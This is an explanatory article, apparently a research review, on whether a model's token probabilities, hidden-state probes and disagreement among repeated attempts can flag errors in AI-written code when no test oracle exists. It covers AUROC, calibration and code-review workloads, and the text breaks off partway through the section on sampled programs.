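# Can a model's uncertainty reveal errors in AI-written code when no test can?

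## The missing answer key: why AI-written code is hard to check

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and judging the outputs. Over decades of work, researchers have had a good deal of success generating inputs automatically, but judging the outputs has proved harder. It requires an *oracle*, any procedure that decides whether a program's output for a given input is right, and for many programs nobody has one. William Howden introduced the term in 1978, and testers call the difficulty of finding an oracle the oracle problem.

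Large language models have made the problem more pressing. They often write code from a short request in ordinary English, and that request may be the only statement of what the code should do. They also produce signs of uncertainty. A model assigns a probability to each token, or small piece of text, that it generates. It may write a different program when run again, and it can output a confidence rating when a user asks for one. Several lines of research treat these signs as a warning that the code is wrong. A *substitute oracle* is a signal or check that warns of errors in code when no oracle is available. How good it has to be depends on what real oracles are based on and how much time people have to act as oracles themselves.

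### Where a verdict gets its authority

Consider a small task. Given a list of numbers and a threshold, a program should return True if any two of the numbers are closer together than the threshold, and False otherwise. This attempt, in the language Python, is faulty:

```
def has_close_pair(numbers, threshold):
    for i in range(len(numbers) - 1):
        if abs(numbers[i] - numbers[i + 1]) < threshold:
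            return True
    return False
```

The loop compares each number only with the next one in the list. On the list 1.0, 5.0, 1.1 with a threshold of 0.3, the right answer is True, because 1.0 and 1.1 are only 0.1 apart, but the program finds gaps of 4.0 and 3.9 and returns False. It still runs without an error message and is often right. It gives the right answer on every sorted list, because the two closest numbers in a sorted list are always next to each other. Its True answers are also always right, because a close pair of neighbours is a close pair in the list. The only wrong answers are some of its False ones, and identifying them requires an oracle.

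*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard account of what that would involve. It defines an oracle as a function that takes a record of what a tester did to a program and then observed, and returns true or false. The function is partial, meaning it may return no verdict for some records. The paper also defines the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that covers every record and is always right. An oracle is *sound* if everything it accepts is right by the ground truth, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is right. In general, no oracle can be both. Checking only that the program did not crash is complete for the list task, since no correct answer involves a crash, but it is badly unsound, because it accepts the wrong answer False for 1.0, 5.0, 1.1.

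A formal specification comes closest to the ground truth. For the list task, it is one line stating that the output is True exactly when there are two different positions *i* and *j* with |*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*| < *t*, where *t* is the threshold. This covers every possible list, and it is authoritative because whoever decided what the program should do wrote it down separately from any code. Testers seldom have a formal specification. Barr and colleagues observe that specifications, when they exist at all, quickly fall out of date. Even a current one may be too abstract to compare directly with a program's output.

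A reference implementation, a second program for the same task, also covers every input. Here it could be a slow program that compares every number with every other. Davis and Weyuker proposed this kind of check, which they called a pseudo-oracle, for programs "written in order to determine the answer in the first place". The second program can also be wrong, but it is useful as a check because two teams working separately are less likely to make the same error. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, ranks such references by how independent they are, with separately developed programs highest, comparisons among existing programs next, and agreement among several programs from one model lowest.

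Most working programmers rely on something weaker, a suite of tests. Each test pairs one input with an expected output, and is only as reliable as the source of that output. If a person derived it from the requirements, the test is as good as the requirements for that input. Tools can also build tests by recording what the code returns today. Oracles of this sort catch later changes in behaviour, as Mughal and Bilal point out, but they miss any bug that was already there. Even tests with correct expected outputs leave gaps. For the list task, a suite of ten sorted lists with correct answers might look adequate, but the faulty loop would pass all ten tests.

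Crashes are even easier to check for, because they need no expected output. Barr and colleagues call this kind of check an implicit oracle. It relies on general knowledge that holds for nearly all programs, such as that a program should not write past the end of its memory. In *fuzzing*, testers feed a program random inputs and wait for it to crash. They find many security holes this way, but no amount of fuzzing would make the list program crash.

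When no specification, second program or useful test exists, a person has to decide whether the code's behaviour is correct. People can draw on informal expectations and knowledge of the field that aren't written in any file, and Barr and colleagues allow that, on one philosophical view, correctness simply is a human assessment. The practical problem is the effort this takes, and part of their survey covers ways to reduce it, from cutting redundant tests to choosing more natural inputs. In one series of case studies, people judged test cases faster and more accurately when the text in them was readable than when it was an arbitrary string of characters. People also make mistakes. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats every oracle as a heuristic that will sometimes lead to the wrong decision.

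Mughal and Bilal propose asking, for any oracle, what someone could cite to defend its verdict. Just over half of the studies they reviewed reach a verdict without a specification. Some of these rely on what a language model learned in training, a source of authority with no counterpart in the 2015 survey. An uncertainty signal has much the same basis. A developer who rejects a program because the model seemed unsure of it can cite only the model, not a document or a second team. Mughal and Bilal hold that the source of authority limits how far anyone should trust a verdict, but this is a conceptual claim that they did not test against error rates. A signal with weak authority could still be right most of the time, so measurements of its accuracy matter.

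### More code than people can read

Because there are so few automatic oracles, much of the checking falls to code review. A developer or an AI system submits a batch of changes, called a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it joins the shared code. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides the best evidence on how AI has affected this process. It uses records from Jellyfish, a company that helps firms track their engineering teams' activity. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so the study can compare trends at early adopters with trends at firms that adopted later or not at all. The comparison is fair only if these trends would have been similar without the AI tools.

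The November 2026 version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms up to August, according to *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026). After a firm adopted coding agents, which are language models that edit files, run commands and test their work over many steps, its engineers added 44% more lines of code and opened 35.7% more pull requests. They finished 13.7% more tasks, though that estimate was on the border of statistical significance. Pull requests took 56.1% longer to go from submission to approval, and reviewers left 38.6% more comments per change. In the August version, which had data only up to March, the increases in lines and pull requests were 30% and 23%.

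Chen and Stratton, however, found no significant change in bug reports per developer, and they estimate that firms moved labour from coding (down 22.7%) to reviewing (up 43.4%). On this evidence the human oracle still works, but it takes more labour. Woodruff adds two fair reservations: a company that buys engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most, and a count of bug reports is a poor guide to outages. Even so, the finding suggests that a substitute oracle would mainly save reviewers' attention. The possible saving is large. In the study's simulation, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review keeps its current pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding does.

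*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. A value that low means that one can hardly replace the other, so a large increase in AI-written code adds little unless human work grows with it. Meanwhile, the amount of AI-written code is growing. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 10% of the users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, manage three or more agents at once at some point each week.

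Kerner's *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…* (2026) reports on a survey by the trade publication LeadDev of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished it. In the survey, 45% of respondents called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, a finding that serves the interests of the survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. While 82% said that developers still review most or all AI-generated code by hand, 58% said they understand the intent of a change but not every detail. The fault in the list program is the sort of error such a reading would miss, because the program's intent is plain and the mistake is in one index. The survey also found that 68% said reviewers do not consistently know which changes need a closer look.

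Using AI to review code has not clearly reduced developers' review workload. Pipeline Mag's *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026) describes a Microsoft-affiliated survey of 2,590 developers at one large software company. Developers who used AI review liked it and thought it made them faster, but they were no less overloaded with pull requests than those who didn't use it. This is only an association, and the busiest teams may have been the most eager to try the tools.

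### Telling a good score from a useless one

AI-written code gives a reviewer few hints about where to look. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) points out that a reviewer knows the history of a colleague's work and can ask the colleague about it, whereas a model presents every line with the same apparent confidence, however uncertain it was when it wrote the line. An uncertainty signal is a score meant to recover how uncertain the model was. It resembles what Barr and colleagues call a probabilistic oracle, which returns a number between 0 and 1 instead of true or false. Researchers test such a score on programs for which they do have an oracle, comparing the score with the oracle's results.

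One common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen wrong program gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two wrong programs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three right ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each wrong program with each right one gives six pairs, and the wrong program scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so dividing them all by ten would not change the AUROC.

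*Calibration* concerns the numbers themselves. A score is calibrated if, of all the programs to which it gives an 80% chance of being right, about 80% are right. This sounds like the more demanding standard, and in one way it is no standard at all. Take 100 programs, of which 60 are right, and three ways of scoring them:

| Scoring method | Stated chance of being right | Programs | Actually right | AUROC |
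|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate for everyone | 60% | 100 | 60 | 0.5 |
| Two groups | 90% | 50 | 45 | 0.81 |
| | 30% | 50 | 15 | |
| Right order, arbitrary numbers | 52% | 60 | 60 | 1.0 |
| | 51% | 40 | 0 | |

The first method gives every program the base rate, the overall share that are right. It is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a reviewer choose which programs to read. The two-group method is also calibrated, and it does help. A reviewer with time for 50 programs who chooses the low-scoring half will read 35 of the 40 wrong ones, compared with an average of 20 when picking at random. The other five are in the 90% group. These are *overconfident failures*, wrong programs with scores typical of right ones, and a reviewer who trusts the score never sees them. The last method ranks the programs perfectly, but its numbers are misleading because a program scored at 51% is certain to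 be wrong. It would work well for sorting a review queue but badly for deciding whether a program is safe enough to run unread.

A substitute oracle therefore has to separate right programs from wrong ones before its calibration is useful, and its scores have to keep the same meaning over time. Suppose a team accepts every program that scores 90% or more, having checked that nine in ten of them are right. Then the supplier updates the model, or the work moves from small functions to database changes, and the share of programs scoring 90% that are right falls to seven in ten. The team doesn't notice, because it has no oracle to check the programs against. The only remedy is to keep testing the score on new cases with known answers, which take human time to produce.

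The hardest requirement is that the check should fail for different reasons than the code does. Suppose 10 programs in 100 are wrong and the check catches nine faults in ten. If its misses are unrelated to how the faults arose, about one wrong program gets through. If the misunderstanding that produced the faults also shapes the check, all ten may get through, however well the check catches other faults. This is a practical danger, since 47% of respondents in the LeadDev survey said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote.

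The list task shows how this could happen. A model that treats "any two numbers" as "any two neighbours" will write the faulty loop. If someone asks it for tests, it may well supply one that expects False for 1.0, 5.0, 1.1. A second attempt could repeat the same loop, with high token probabilities throughout and a confident statement at the end. Barr and colleagues show that a tester can get as close to certainty as desired by repeatedly consulting a probabilistic oracle, provided that each answer is more likely to be right than wrong on the case being tested. That condition fails when the model has misunderstood the task, so its later answers are as likely to be wrong as its first.

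## Token probabilities and internal states

The uncertainty signals that take the least computation come from probabilities that a language model already produces. The model writes a program one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the request and the code so far, and the software running the model picks one token. A finished program of *n* tokens therefore comes with a list of *n* probabilities, *p*₁ to *pₙ*, one for each token. Using this list as a substitute oracle means reducing it to a single score that tends to be lower when the program is wrong.

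### From a list of probabilities to one score

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Entropy*, set out the common ways of doing this. Three formulas underlie most of them:

```
length-normalised sequence probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)
minimum token probability = the smallest of p₁, p₂, …, pₙ
token entropy at one position = −Σ q log q, over the probabilities q
                                of all tokens in the vocabulary
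```

The product in the first formula is the probability of the whole text. Every extra token shrinks it, so without the *n*-th root, long programs would look worse than short ones just because of their length.

Suppose a model writes five tokens with probabilities 0.99, 0.95, 0.60, 0.98 and 0.99. Their product is 0.547, and the length-normalised probability, which is the fifth root of that product, is 0.886. If 45 more tokens follow, each with a probability of 0.99, the length-normalised probability rises to 0.979. It would be 0.989 if the doubtful token had also had a probability of 0.99, so one doubtful token in fifty lowers this score by only 0.01. The same token lowers the minimum probability from 0.95 to 0.60.

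Entropy also takes account of the tokens that the model did not write. If the chosen token has a probability of 0.60 and a single rival has the other 0.40, the entropy is 0.67 (using natural logarithms). If forty rivals share that 0.40 equally, the entropy is 2.15. Scores based only on the chosen token are the same in both cases.

An entropy score for a program can average over all its tokens or use only the few most uncertain ones. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) argues for the second approach because a single wrong operator can break a program, and averaging dilutes the signal from the few tokens that determine correctness. Its score is the mean of the five highest token entropies. Bouchard and colleagues use a similar score, minimum token negentropy. At each position, they take the few most likely tokens, rescale their probabilities to sum to 1, compute the entropy, divide it by its maximum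 possible value and subtract the result from 1. The program's score is the lowest of these values. A score of 0 means that the top candidates were equally likely at some position, and a score near 1 means that one candidate dominated at every position.

### Why a likely text can be a wrong program

All of these scores measure how predictable the text is, given what came before it. The faulty list program, which compares each number only with its neighbour, shows why predictable code can still be wrong. Once the model has written a single loop and the words `abs(numbers[i] - numbers[`, the continuation `i + 1` is almost the only sensible one, so it will get a high probability. The mistake comes earlier, after the first loop header, where the faulty version goes straight to the comparison instead of opening a second loop. A score can reveal the mistake only if the model gave the second loop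 substantial probability at that point. A model that has misread the task may give it almost none, and then no token in the program will look uncertain.

A model can also be uncertain when its program is correct. It may spread its probability over several good names for a variable, or over two loops that do the same thing. *Code Is More Than Text* reports that, with the model Qwen3-14B, entropy in the code alone gave an AUROC of 0.716, while entropy in the comments alone gave 0.375. The result for comments is worse than guessing because high comment entropy was more typical of correct programs than of wrong ones.

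Researchers have found cases where a model assigns a high probability to a wrong program. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) shows two solutions that the model CodeLlama wrote for one task, with similar average token probabilities. One compares all pairs of elements and passes the tests, while the other compares only adjacent elements and fails. In an example from *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro and Devanbu, 2025), the task is to add up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. CodeLlama assigns a higher probability to a program that steps through the odd positions than to a correct one. The correct program is a dense one-liner and the wrong one is a plain loop, so the probabilities may partly reflect which style is more common.

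### How four small models scored

Early work on token probabilities for code was fairly encouraging. According to Bouchard and colleagues, a 2024 paper by Spiess and colleagues found that confidence scores based on token probabilities were better calibrated than the confidence a model states in words. But stated confidence is a weak baseline, and *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Sharma and David, 2025) found no meaningful correlation between a program's log-probability and its correctness.

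Rathnasuriya and Yang made the most detailed study of how these signals fail. They tested CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, OpenCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder, four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, all trained for code and tuned to follow instructions. The tasks were Python problems with tests, taken from HumanEval+ (164 short functions), MBPP+ (378 introductory exercises) and BigCodeBench (1,140 tasks that call outside libraries).

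Each generated program received 17 scores. Seven used the token probabilities of a single program, and the others came from comparing repeated attempts or asking a model to judge the code. On HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the best AUROC for each pairing of model and benchmark ranged from 0.598 to 0.696. The best-performing score varied between pairings. One token score that adjusts for the influence of the prompt was best for Qwen2.5-Coder on HumanEval+, at 0.681, but it fell to 0.546 for the same model on MBPP+ and was close to chance for CodeLlama and OpenCoder on HumanEval+. The highest AUROC, 0.696, came from a method that needs repeated attempts. Plain sequence probability ranged from 0.517 to 0.670.

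Another six scores used only the prompt, before the model had written any code. The highest AUROC among these was 0.70, for CodeLlama on HumanEval+, and most settings fell between 0.52 and 0.62.

The averages behind these results show how little room there is to separate right from wrong. This table gives the mean token probability of the programs that passed and the programs that failed:

| Model | HumanEval+: passed / failed | MBPP+: passed / failed | BigCodeBench: passed / failed |
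|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 0.962 / 0.956 | 0.925 / 0.919 | 0.943 / 0.956 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 0.951 / 0.943 | 0.944 / 0.938 | 0.913 / 0.909 |
| OpenCoder | 0.956 / 0.948 | 0.924 / 0.922 | 0.936 / 0.934 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.947 / 0.935 | 0.901 / 0.881 | 0.897 / 0.920 |

Most figures are above 0.9, for failures as well as successes. Several of the gaps between the two groups are statistically significant, but that only means the averages really differ. For CodeLlama on HumanEval+, the gap is 0.006, while scores within each group typically vary by twice that much, so the groups overlap heavily.

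On BigCodeBench the order reversed for CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, whose failed programs had higher average token probabilities than their successful ones. The gap widened when the average included only the least probable tenth of the tokens. For CodeLlama, that average was 0.730 in failed programs and 0.602 in successful ones.

Rathnasuriya and Yang then tested *selective acceptance*, in which a team accepts the programs with the best scores and sends the rest to further checks or to a person. On MBPP+, this raised the share of correct programs among those accepted for some models. CodeLlama solved 46.0% of the tasks overall, but 65.8% of its programs in the top tenth by average probability were correct (25 of 38). For Qwen2.5-Coder, accuracy rose from 65.9% overall to 80.0% in the top quarter. OpenCoder, the most accurate of the four models overall, showed no gain. Its accuracy was 71.2%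 over all tasks, 71.1% in the top tenth and 67.4% in the top quarter.

On BigCodeBench, selective acceptance failed completely for CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder. None of the 114 highest-scoring programs from either model was correct, whereas a random 114 would have included about seven correct programs from CodeLlama and nine from Qwen2.5-Coder. Even CodeLlama's top quarter, 285 programs, contained no correct ones. This is an extreme setting, since the models solved only 6.5% and 8.2% of the tasks. The failures' high scores suggest that some consist almost entirely of near-certain tokens, as stock or repetitive text would, but Rathnasuriya and Yang do not examine what these programs have in common.

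### Better numbers, same ranking

If the scores are informative but badly scaled, rescaling could correct them. Rathnasuriya and Yang tried two standard methods. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve from scores to observed success rates, and isotonic regression fits a series of rising steps. They measured the results with the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average of (*stated probability* − *outcome*)², where the outcome is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

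CodeLlama on BigCodeBench shows what happened. Taken at face value as a chance of success, the average token probability gives a Brier score of 0.856, which is terrible, because it promises about 95% success for programs that nearly always fail. Platt scaling cuts this to 0.061. But someone who ignored the programs and gave each one a 6.5% chance would also score 0.065 × 0.935, or 0.061. The Brier skill score makes this comparison explicit:

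```
skill = 1 − (Brier score ÷ Brier score of the base rate)
```

A skill of 0 means no improvement on the base rate, and 1 means perfect prediction. Here the skill was about 0.001. The highest value for any model and score was 0.041, for Qwen2.5-Coder on MBPP+. Calibration had corrected the scale of the numbers, but they still barely distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones.

Training a model to follow instructions can also raise the scores without making them more useful. After this training, the average token probability of OpenCoder's failed programs on MBPP+ rose from 0.869 to 0.922, and their entropy fell by half. The successful programs shifted by a similar amount, so the AUROC changed little, from 0.523 to 0.509. DeepSeek-Coder's failed programs also became more probable, but its AUROC improved from 0.439 to 0.565. An acceptance threshold tuned on one version of a model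 may therefore not work for the next version.

Two other remedies fell short. When Rathnasuriya and Yang had the models try each MBPP+ task 50 times, CodeLlama still left about 90 tasks unsolved, and the two best models left 45 to 50. They also prompted the models to write code only if more than 95% confident and otherwise to answer "I don't know", but the models tended to write code anyway.

### Why other studies report higher scores

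Bouchard and colleagues got noticeably better results from token probabilities. They tested three Gemini 2.5 models from Google and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o on LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 programming-contest problems. Minimum token negentropy reached an AUROC of 0.766 to 0.797, compared with a ceiling of 0.70 for all of Rathnasuriya and Yang's scores. (Bouchard and colleagues' main proposal, functional entropy, compares repeated attempts and did better still.)

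Model size alone can't account for the difference. The commercial models almost certainly have far more than 8 billion parameters, but the same five models scored only 0.632 to 0.674 on 386 Java tasks translated from MBPP, the collection from which MBPP+ comes. Those scores are within the range of the small models.

How well token probabilities detect errors depends partly on how they are combined into a score. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on LiveCodeBench, length-normalised sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.580, while minimum token negentropy, which uses only the least certain token, had 0.770 on the same programs. *Code Is More Than Text* found a similar pattern with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on versions of HumanEval in four other languages, where mean entropy scored 0.510 to 0.624 and the mean of the five highest entropies scored 0.625 to 0.690. Rathnasuriya and Yang's AUROC comparison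 did not include a score based on the least certain token, so it may understate how well token probabilities can detect errors.

Yet a better score doesn't rescue the method everywhere. In *Code Is More Than Text*, the top-five entropy of Qwen3-14B had an AUROC of 0.813 on the introductory part of APPS, a collection of contest problems, and only 0.570 on MBPP. Its average over four benchmarks was 0.728 for that model but 0.588 for DeepSeek-Coder-V2. Here is how the three studies compare:

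| Study | Score | Other tasks | Tasks from MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchard and colleagues, five commercial models | Minimum token negentropy | 0.766–0.797 (LiveCodeBench) | 0.632–0.674 (in Java) |
| *Code Is More Than Text*, Qwen3-14B | Top-five entropy | 0.813 (APPS, introductory) | 0.570 |
| Rathnasuriya and Yang, four 7–8B models | Sequence probability | 0.617–0.670 (HumanEval+) | 0.517–0.622 (MBPP+) |

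The drop in Java seems to come more from the tasks than from the language, probably because of how much the tasks vary in difficulty. Qwen3-14B shows the same drop with tasks in Python. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that Java's rigid boilerplate leaves less variation to measure, which may also contribute.

Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and a model solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. A score based only on whether a task is easy or hard will have an AUROC of 0.90. If the model instead solves 60% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones, the same score will have an AUROC of only 0.60. LiveCodeBench ranges from easy problems to very hard ones, while MBPP consists of beginners' exercises. A high AUROC on LiveCodeBench may therefore mean mostly that the model's probabilities are less concentrated when the problem is hard.

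A reviewer with a mixed queue of changes could still use this to start with the hard ones. It would not help a reviewer choose between two programs for the same task, or find the one faulty program among many routine ones.

MBPP's brief descriptions may be a further problem. Ribeiro and Devanbu put the average MBPP+ prompt at 92 characters, compared with 451 for HumanEval. Short descriptions leave the model more to guess, and a model that follows a plausible but wrong reading can still assign high probabilities to its code throughout. None of these studies tested this explanation. If it is right, token scores are weakest for brief, informal requests, which are the most likely to lack an oracle.

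### Reading the hidden states

Before a model produces token probabilities, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token. These lists, called *hidden states*, might hold information about correctness that doesn't show up in the probabilities. To look for it, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input and predicts whether the program is right. Training requires many programs already marked right or wrong, so researchers still need an oracle to label those programs before they can try the probe on new ones.

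The best results from probing hidden states are well above those from token probabilities. In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) trained probes on programs from four open models and reached an AUROC of 0.90 on LiveCodeBench in the best setting. The simplest design, a probe that reads the hidden state of one token, did best, and probes that read the whole sequence of tokens gave no consistent improvement. Klassert put all programs for the same problem in either the training data or the test data, so the probe could not simply memorise answers.

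Much of this signal may again be task difficulty. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 444 LiveCodeBench tasks, a probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.881 whether the first attempt would pass. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, and the probe still scored 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the hidden states. The probe could not have detected a bug in code that didn't exist yet, so it must have picked up something about the task, or about how well the model could handle tasks like it. A probe's 0.90 on finished programs is therefore weaker evidence that hidden states reflect particular mistakes.

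Comparing programs for the same task avoids this problem. Ribeiro and Devanbu gave four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters one correct program and three incorrect ones for each task. They looked for a direction in the models' hidden states that separates correct programs from incorrect ones, then picked the program furthest towards the correct end. On BigCodeBench, this method picked the correct program 50% to 56% of the time. Picking the program with the highest average log-probability succeeded 5% to 6% of the time, far below the 25% expected by chance.

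The design of the test may explain why the result was so far below chance. The correct option was always the benchmark's reference solution, while other language models had written the incorrect ones. A model probably assigns high probability to code written by another model, so the low figure may largely reflect who wrote the code. The hidden-state method could have exploited the same difference. When Ribeiro and Devanbu used it to rank only model-written programs, its advantage was smaller. On HumanEval it raised the rate of first-choice successes by 21.3% on average, compared with 17.7% for RankEF, a model trained specifically to rank code.

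A follow-up paper, *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026), tested how far the signal depends on how it is extracted. None of the 576 configurations was best for every model and benchmark. With one of the better configurations, the Mistral model picked the right program out of four on BigCodeBench 73.5% of the time when the direction came from other BigCodeBench tasks, but 36.3% when it came from MBPP+. The team also tried to isolate correctness by making pairs of programs that differed only in one small deliberate fault. On BigCodeBench, a direction derived from these pairs separated similar pairs with high accuracy, but that accuracy did not carry over to ranking programs that models had written. This method has therefore not isolated a general internal marker of correct code, if one exists.

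Klassert's probes also lost accuracy when the tasks changed. A team would therefore need labelled programs from its own kind of work to test a probe, as it would for a threshold on token probabilities, and more of them to train it. More fundamentally, *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) points out that a probe's success can partly reflect what the probe has learned from its training data, and that the model cannot necessarily use information that an outside classifier can extract.

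Probes may also help find the faulty line. Klassert ranked the lines of programs known to be wrong, and in the best setting the top three included a faulty line 81% of the time. Klassert marked a line as faulty if it changed when a model repaired the program. In one of the two data sets, that was 42% of all lines in the wrong programs, so three lines chosen at random would often include one. The other data set was a harder test because the share was 17%. When the data included both correct and incorrect programs, predicting faulty lines was much harder than judging whole programs.

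Rathnasuriya and Yang also measured the *effective rank* of hidden states in two of their models, CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, on HumanEval+. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions over which a program's hidden states spread out. In many middle and later layers, it was higher for failed programs than for successful ones, even though the token probabilities hardly differed. They call this analysis exploratory and did not build a predictor from it. Program length is one possible confound, because a longer program has more hidden states to spread out, and harder tasks often need longer programs.

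Having a model rewrite its code in response to a weak uncertainty signal can reduce the number of tasks it solves. In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) tested three small models whose mean token entropy correlated only weakly with passing the tests (−0.22 to −0.42). They trained probes on hidden states to predict how much a model's repeated attempts would disagree, and had the model rewrite its program whenever the predicted disagreement was high. This lowered the share of tasks solved by 3 to 10 percentage points in five of six set-ups, because the rewrites often replaced a correct program with a wrong one. Rewriting until the program passed the benchmark's tests raised the share every time, by 6 to 26 points, but that requires a test oracle, which is missing in practice.

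### What closed models expose

Whether a developer can use any of these signals depends on access to the model. Anyone can download an open model's weights and read every token probability and hidden state. Developers using a closed model see only what the provider's interface returns. Rathnasuriya and Yang note that this may include neither token probabilities nor hidden states, which is one reason they studied small open models.

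Token probabilities are available for some commercial models. Bouchard and colleagues obtained them for all five commercial models they used, along with the probabilities of the leading alternatives at each position. Minimum token negentropy needs only these top few candidates, whereas full entropy requires the whole distribution over the vocabulary. Hidden states are harder to obtain. All the probing studies described here used open models, and only the provider could run such a probe on a closed model. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) extends probing to models trained to work as coding agents and finds that their hidden states encode information about the program.

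None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. Those models will fail on fewer tasks, but their remaining failures may not be easier to detect. Of the five models Bouchard and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the most LiveCodeBench problems (91%) but had the lowest AUROC for length-normalised sequence probability.

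## Disagreement between repeated attempts

Another way to look for uncertainty is to have the model write the same program several times and check whether the versions behave alike. Unlike a score built from the token probabilities of one program, this measures what the code does instead of how predictable its text is. It also works with closed models, because it needs neither token probabilities nor hidden states. However, it takes more computation, because the model has to write several programs instead of one.

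### Sampling, grouping and measuring the spread

A developer sends the same request to the model several times. The software running the model picks tokens partly at random, so the resulting programs can differ. A setting called *temperature* controls how often it picks less probable tokens. The developer then groups together the programs that behave alike and computes a number that rises as the programs spread over more groups.

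Suppose a model writes ten programs for the list task from the first section. Seven compare every pair of numbers, and the other three compare only neighbours. The seven may look different as text, but they form one group because they always give the same output. The other three form a second group. The two groups give different answers on the list 1.0, 5.0, 1.1. A developer who sees this knows that something is wrong without knowing the right answer.

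The usual measure of spread is entropy over the groups:

```
H = −Σ p(c) log p(c), over all groups c
```

Here *p*(*c*) is the share of programs in group *c*. With groups of seven and three, *H* is 0.61 (using natural logarithms). It would be 0 if all ten programs behaved alike and 2.30 if no two did. Kuhn and colleagues introduced this measure for ordinary text in 2023 as *semantic entropy*, grouping answers that mean the same thing. Bouchard and colleagues call their version for code *functional entropy*. To get a confidence score between 0 and 1, they divide *H* by its maximum and subtract the result from 1, which gives 0.73 in this example.

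### Deciding which programs behave alike

For ordinary text, researchers often form the groups with a natural language inference model, a classifier trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Bouchard and colleagues found that such a model put all eleven programs in a single group for more than 80% of the Python and SQL tasks. On those tasks, the entropy was zero whether the code was right or wrong. The entropy's AUROC on LiveCodeBench was close to 0.5 for four of the five code-writing models.

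*Code-MUE* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with two functions, one that finds the largest number in a list and one that finds the smallest. Their text is nearly identical, and the crucial difference is that one uses > where the other uses <. Measures of textual similarity rate the functions as almost the same, although they do opposite things.

*Symbolic execution* comes closest to checking strict equivalence, which means that two programs give the same output on every possible input. A tool runs both programs on symbols that stand for any value, records the conditions that lead down each path through the code, and searches for an input on which the outputs differ. Sharma and David use this method in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*. No procedure can settle equivalence for all programs, so they gave the tool ten seconds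 per pair and treated two programs as equivalent if it found no difference. If the tool runs out of time before finding a real difference, the model looks more certain than it is.

They sampled five programs per problem from GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older OpenAI model. On the easy LiveCodeBench problems, entropy had a correlation of −0.56 with the share of tests that the model's top-ranked program passed. Giving every program equal weight, instead of weighting by token probability, changed this only to −0.51. With the original text-based grouping, the correlation was −0.04. (The entropy formula printed in the paper omits the factor *p*(*c*) before the logarithm, so its values are not comparable with those of other studies.)

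Bouchard and colleagues replaced the text classifier with a general language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it whether two programs would produce the same outputs for all valid inputs. This comparison doesn't require running the code, so the method also works when the code needs a private database or a missing library. They checked Gemini's judgments by running programs from their strongest and weakest models. On Python tasks, 96.1% of the groups of two or more programs that Gemini judged equivalent contained only programs with identical outputs on the test inputs. Gemini more often separated programs that behaved alike, which affected 10% to 18% of the Python programs and at most 42% to 45% of the SQL queries. These splits make the model that wrote the code look less certain than it is, which is the safer error for a warning signal.

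The most direct method is to run the programs. This requires test inputs but not expected outputs, which are the hard part of testing. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026) generates inputs by making many small changes to a few samples, such as adding 1 to a number or swapping two items in a list. Code-MUE uses up to twenty inputs per task. About half are boundary cases, such as zero or an empty list, and a language model writes the rest as examples of typical use.

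This method can miss differences between programs that agree on every input tried but not on others. If all the inputs were sorted lists, for instance, the ten list programs would form one group.

Running the programs also shows how often they differ. Ordinary grouping treats two programs that differ on one input in twenty like two that differ on all of them. Code-MUE keeps this information in a table of agreement:

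```
W[i][j] = share of inputs on which programs i and j behave the same
U = −Σ λ log λ, over the eigenvalues λ of W/N, for N programs
```

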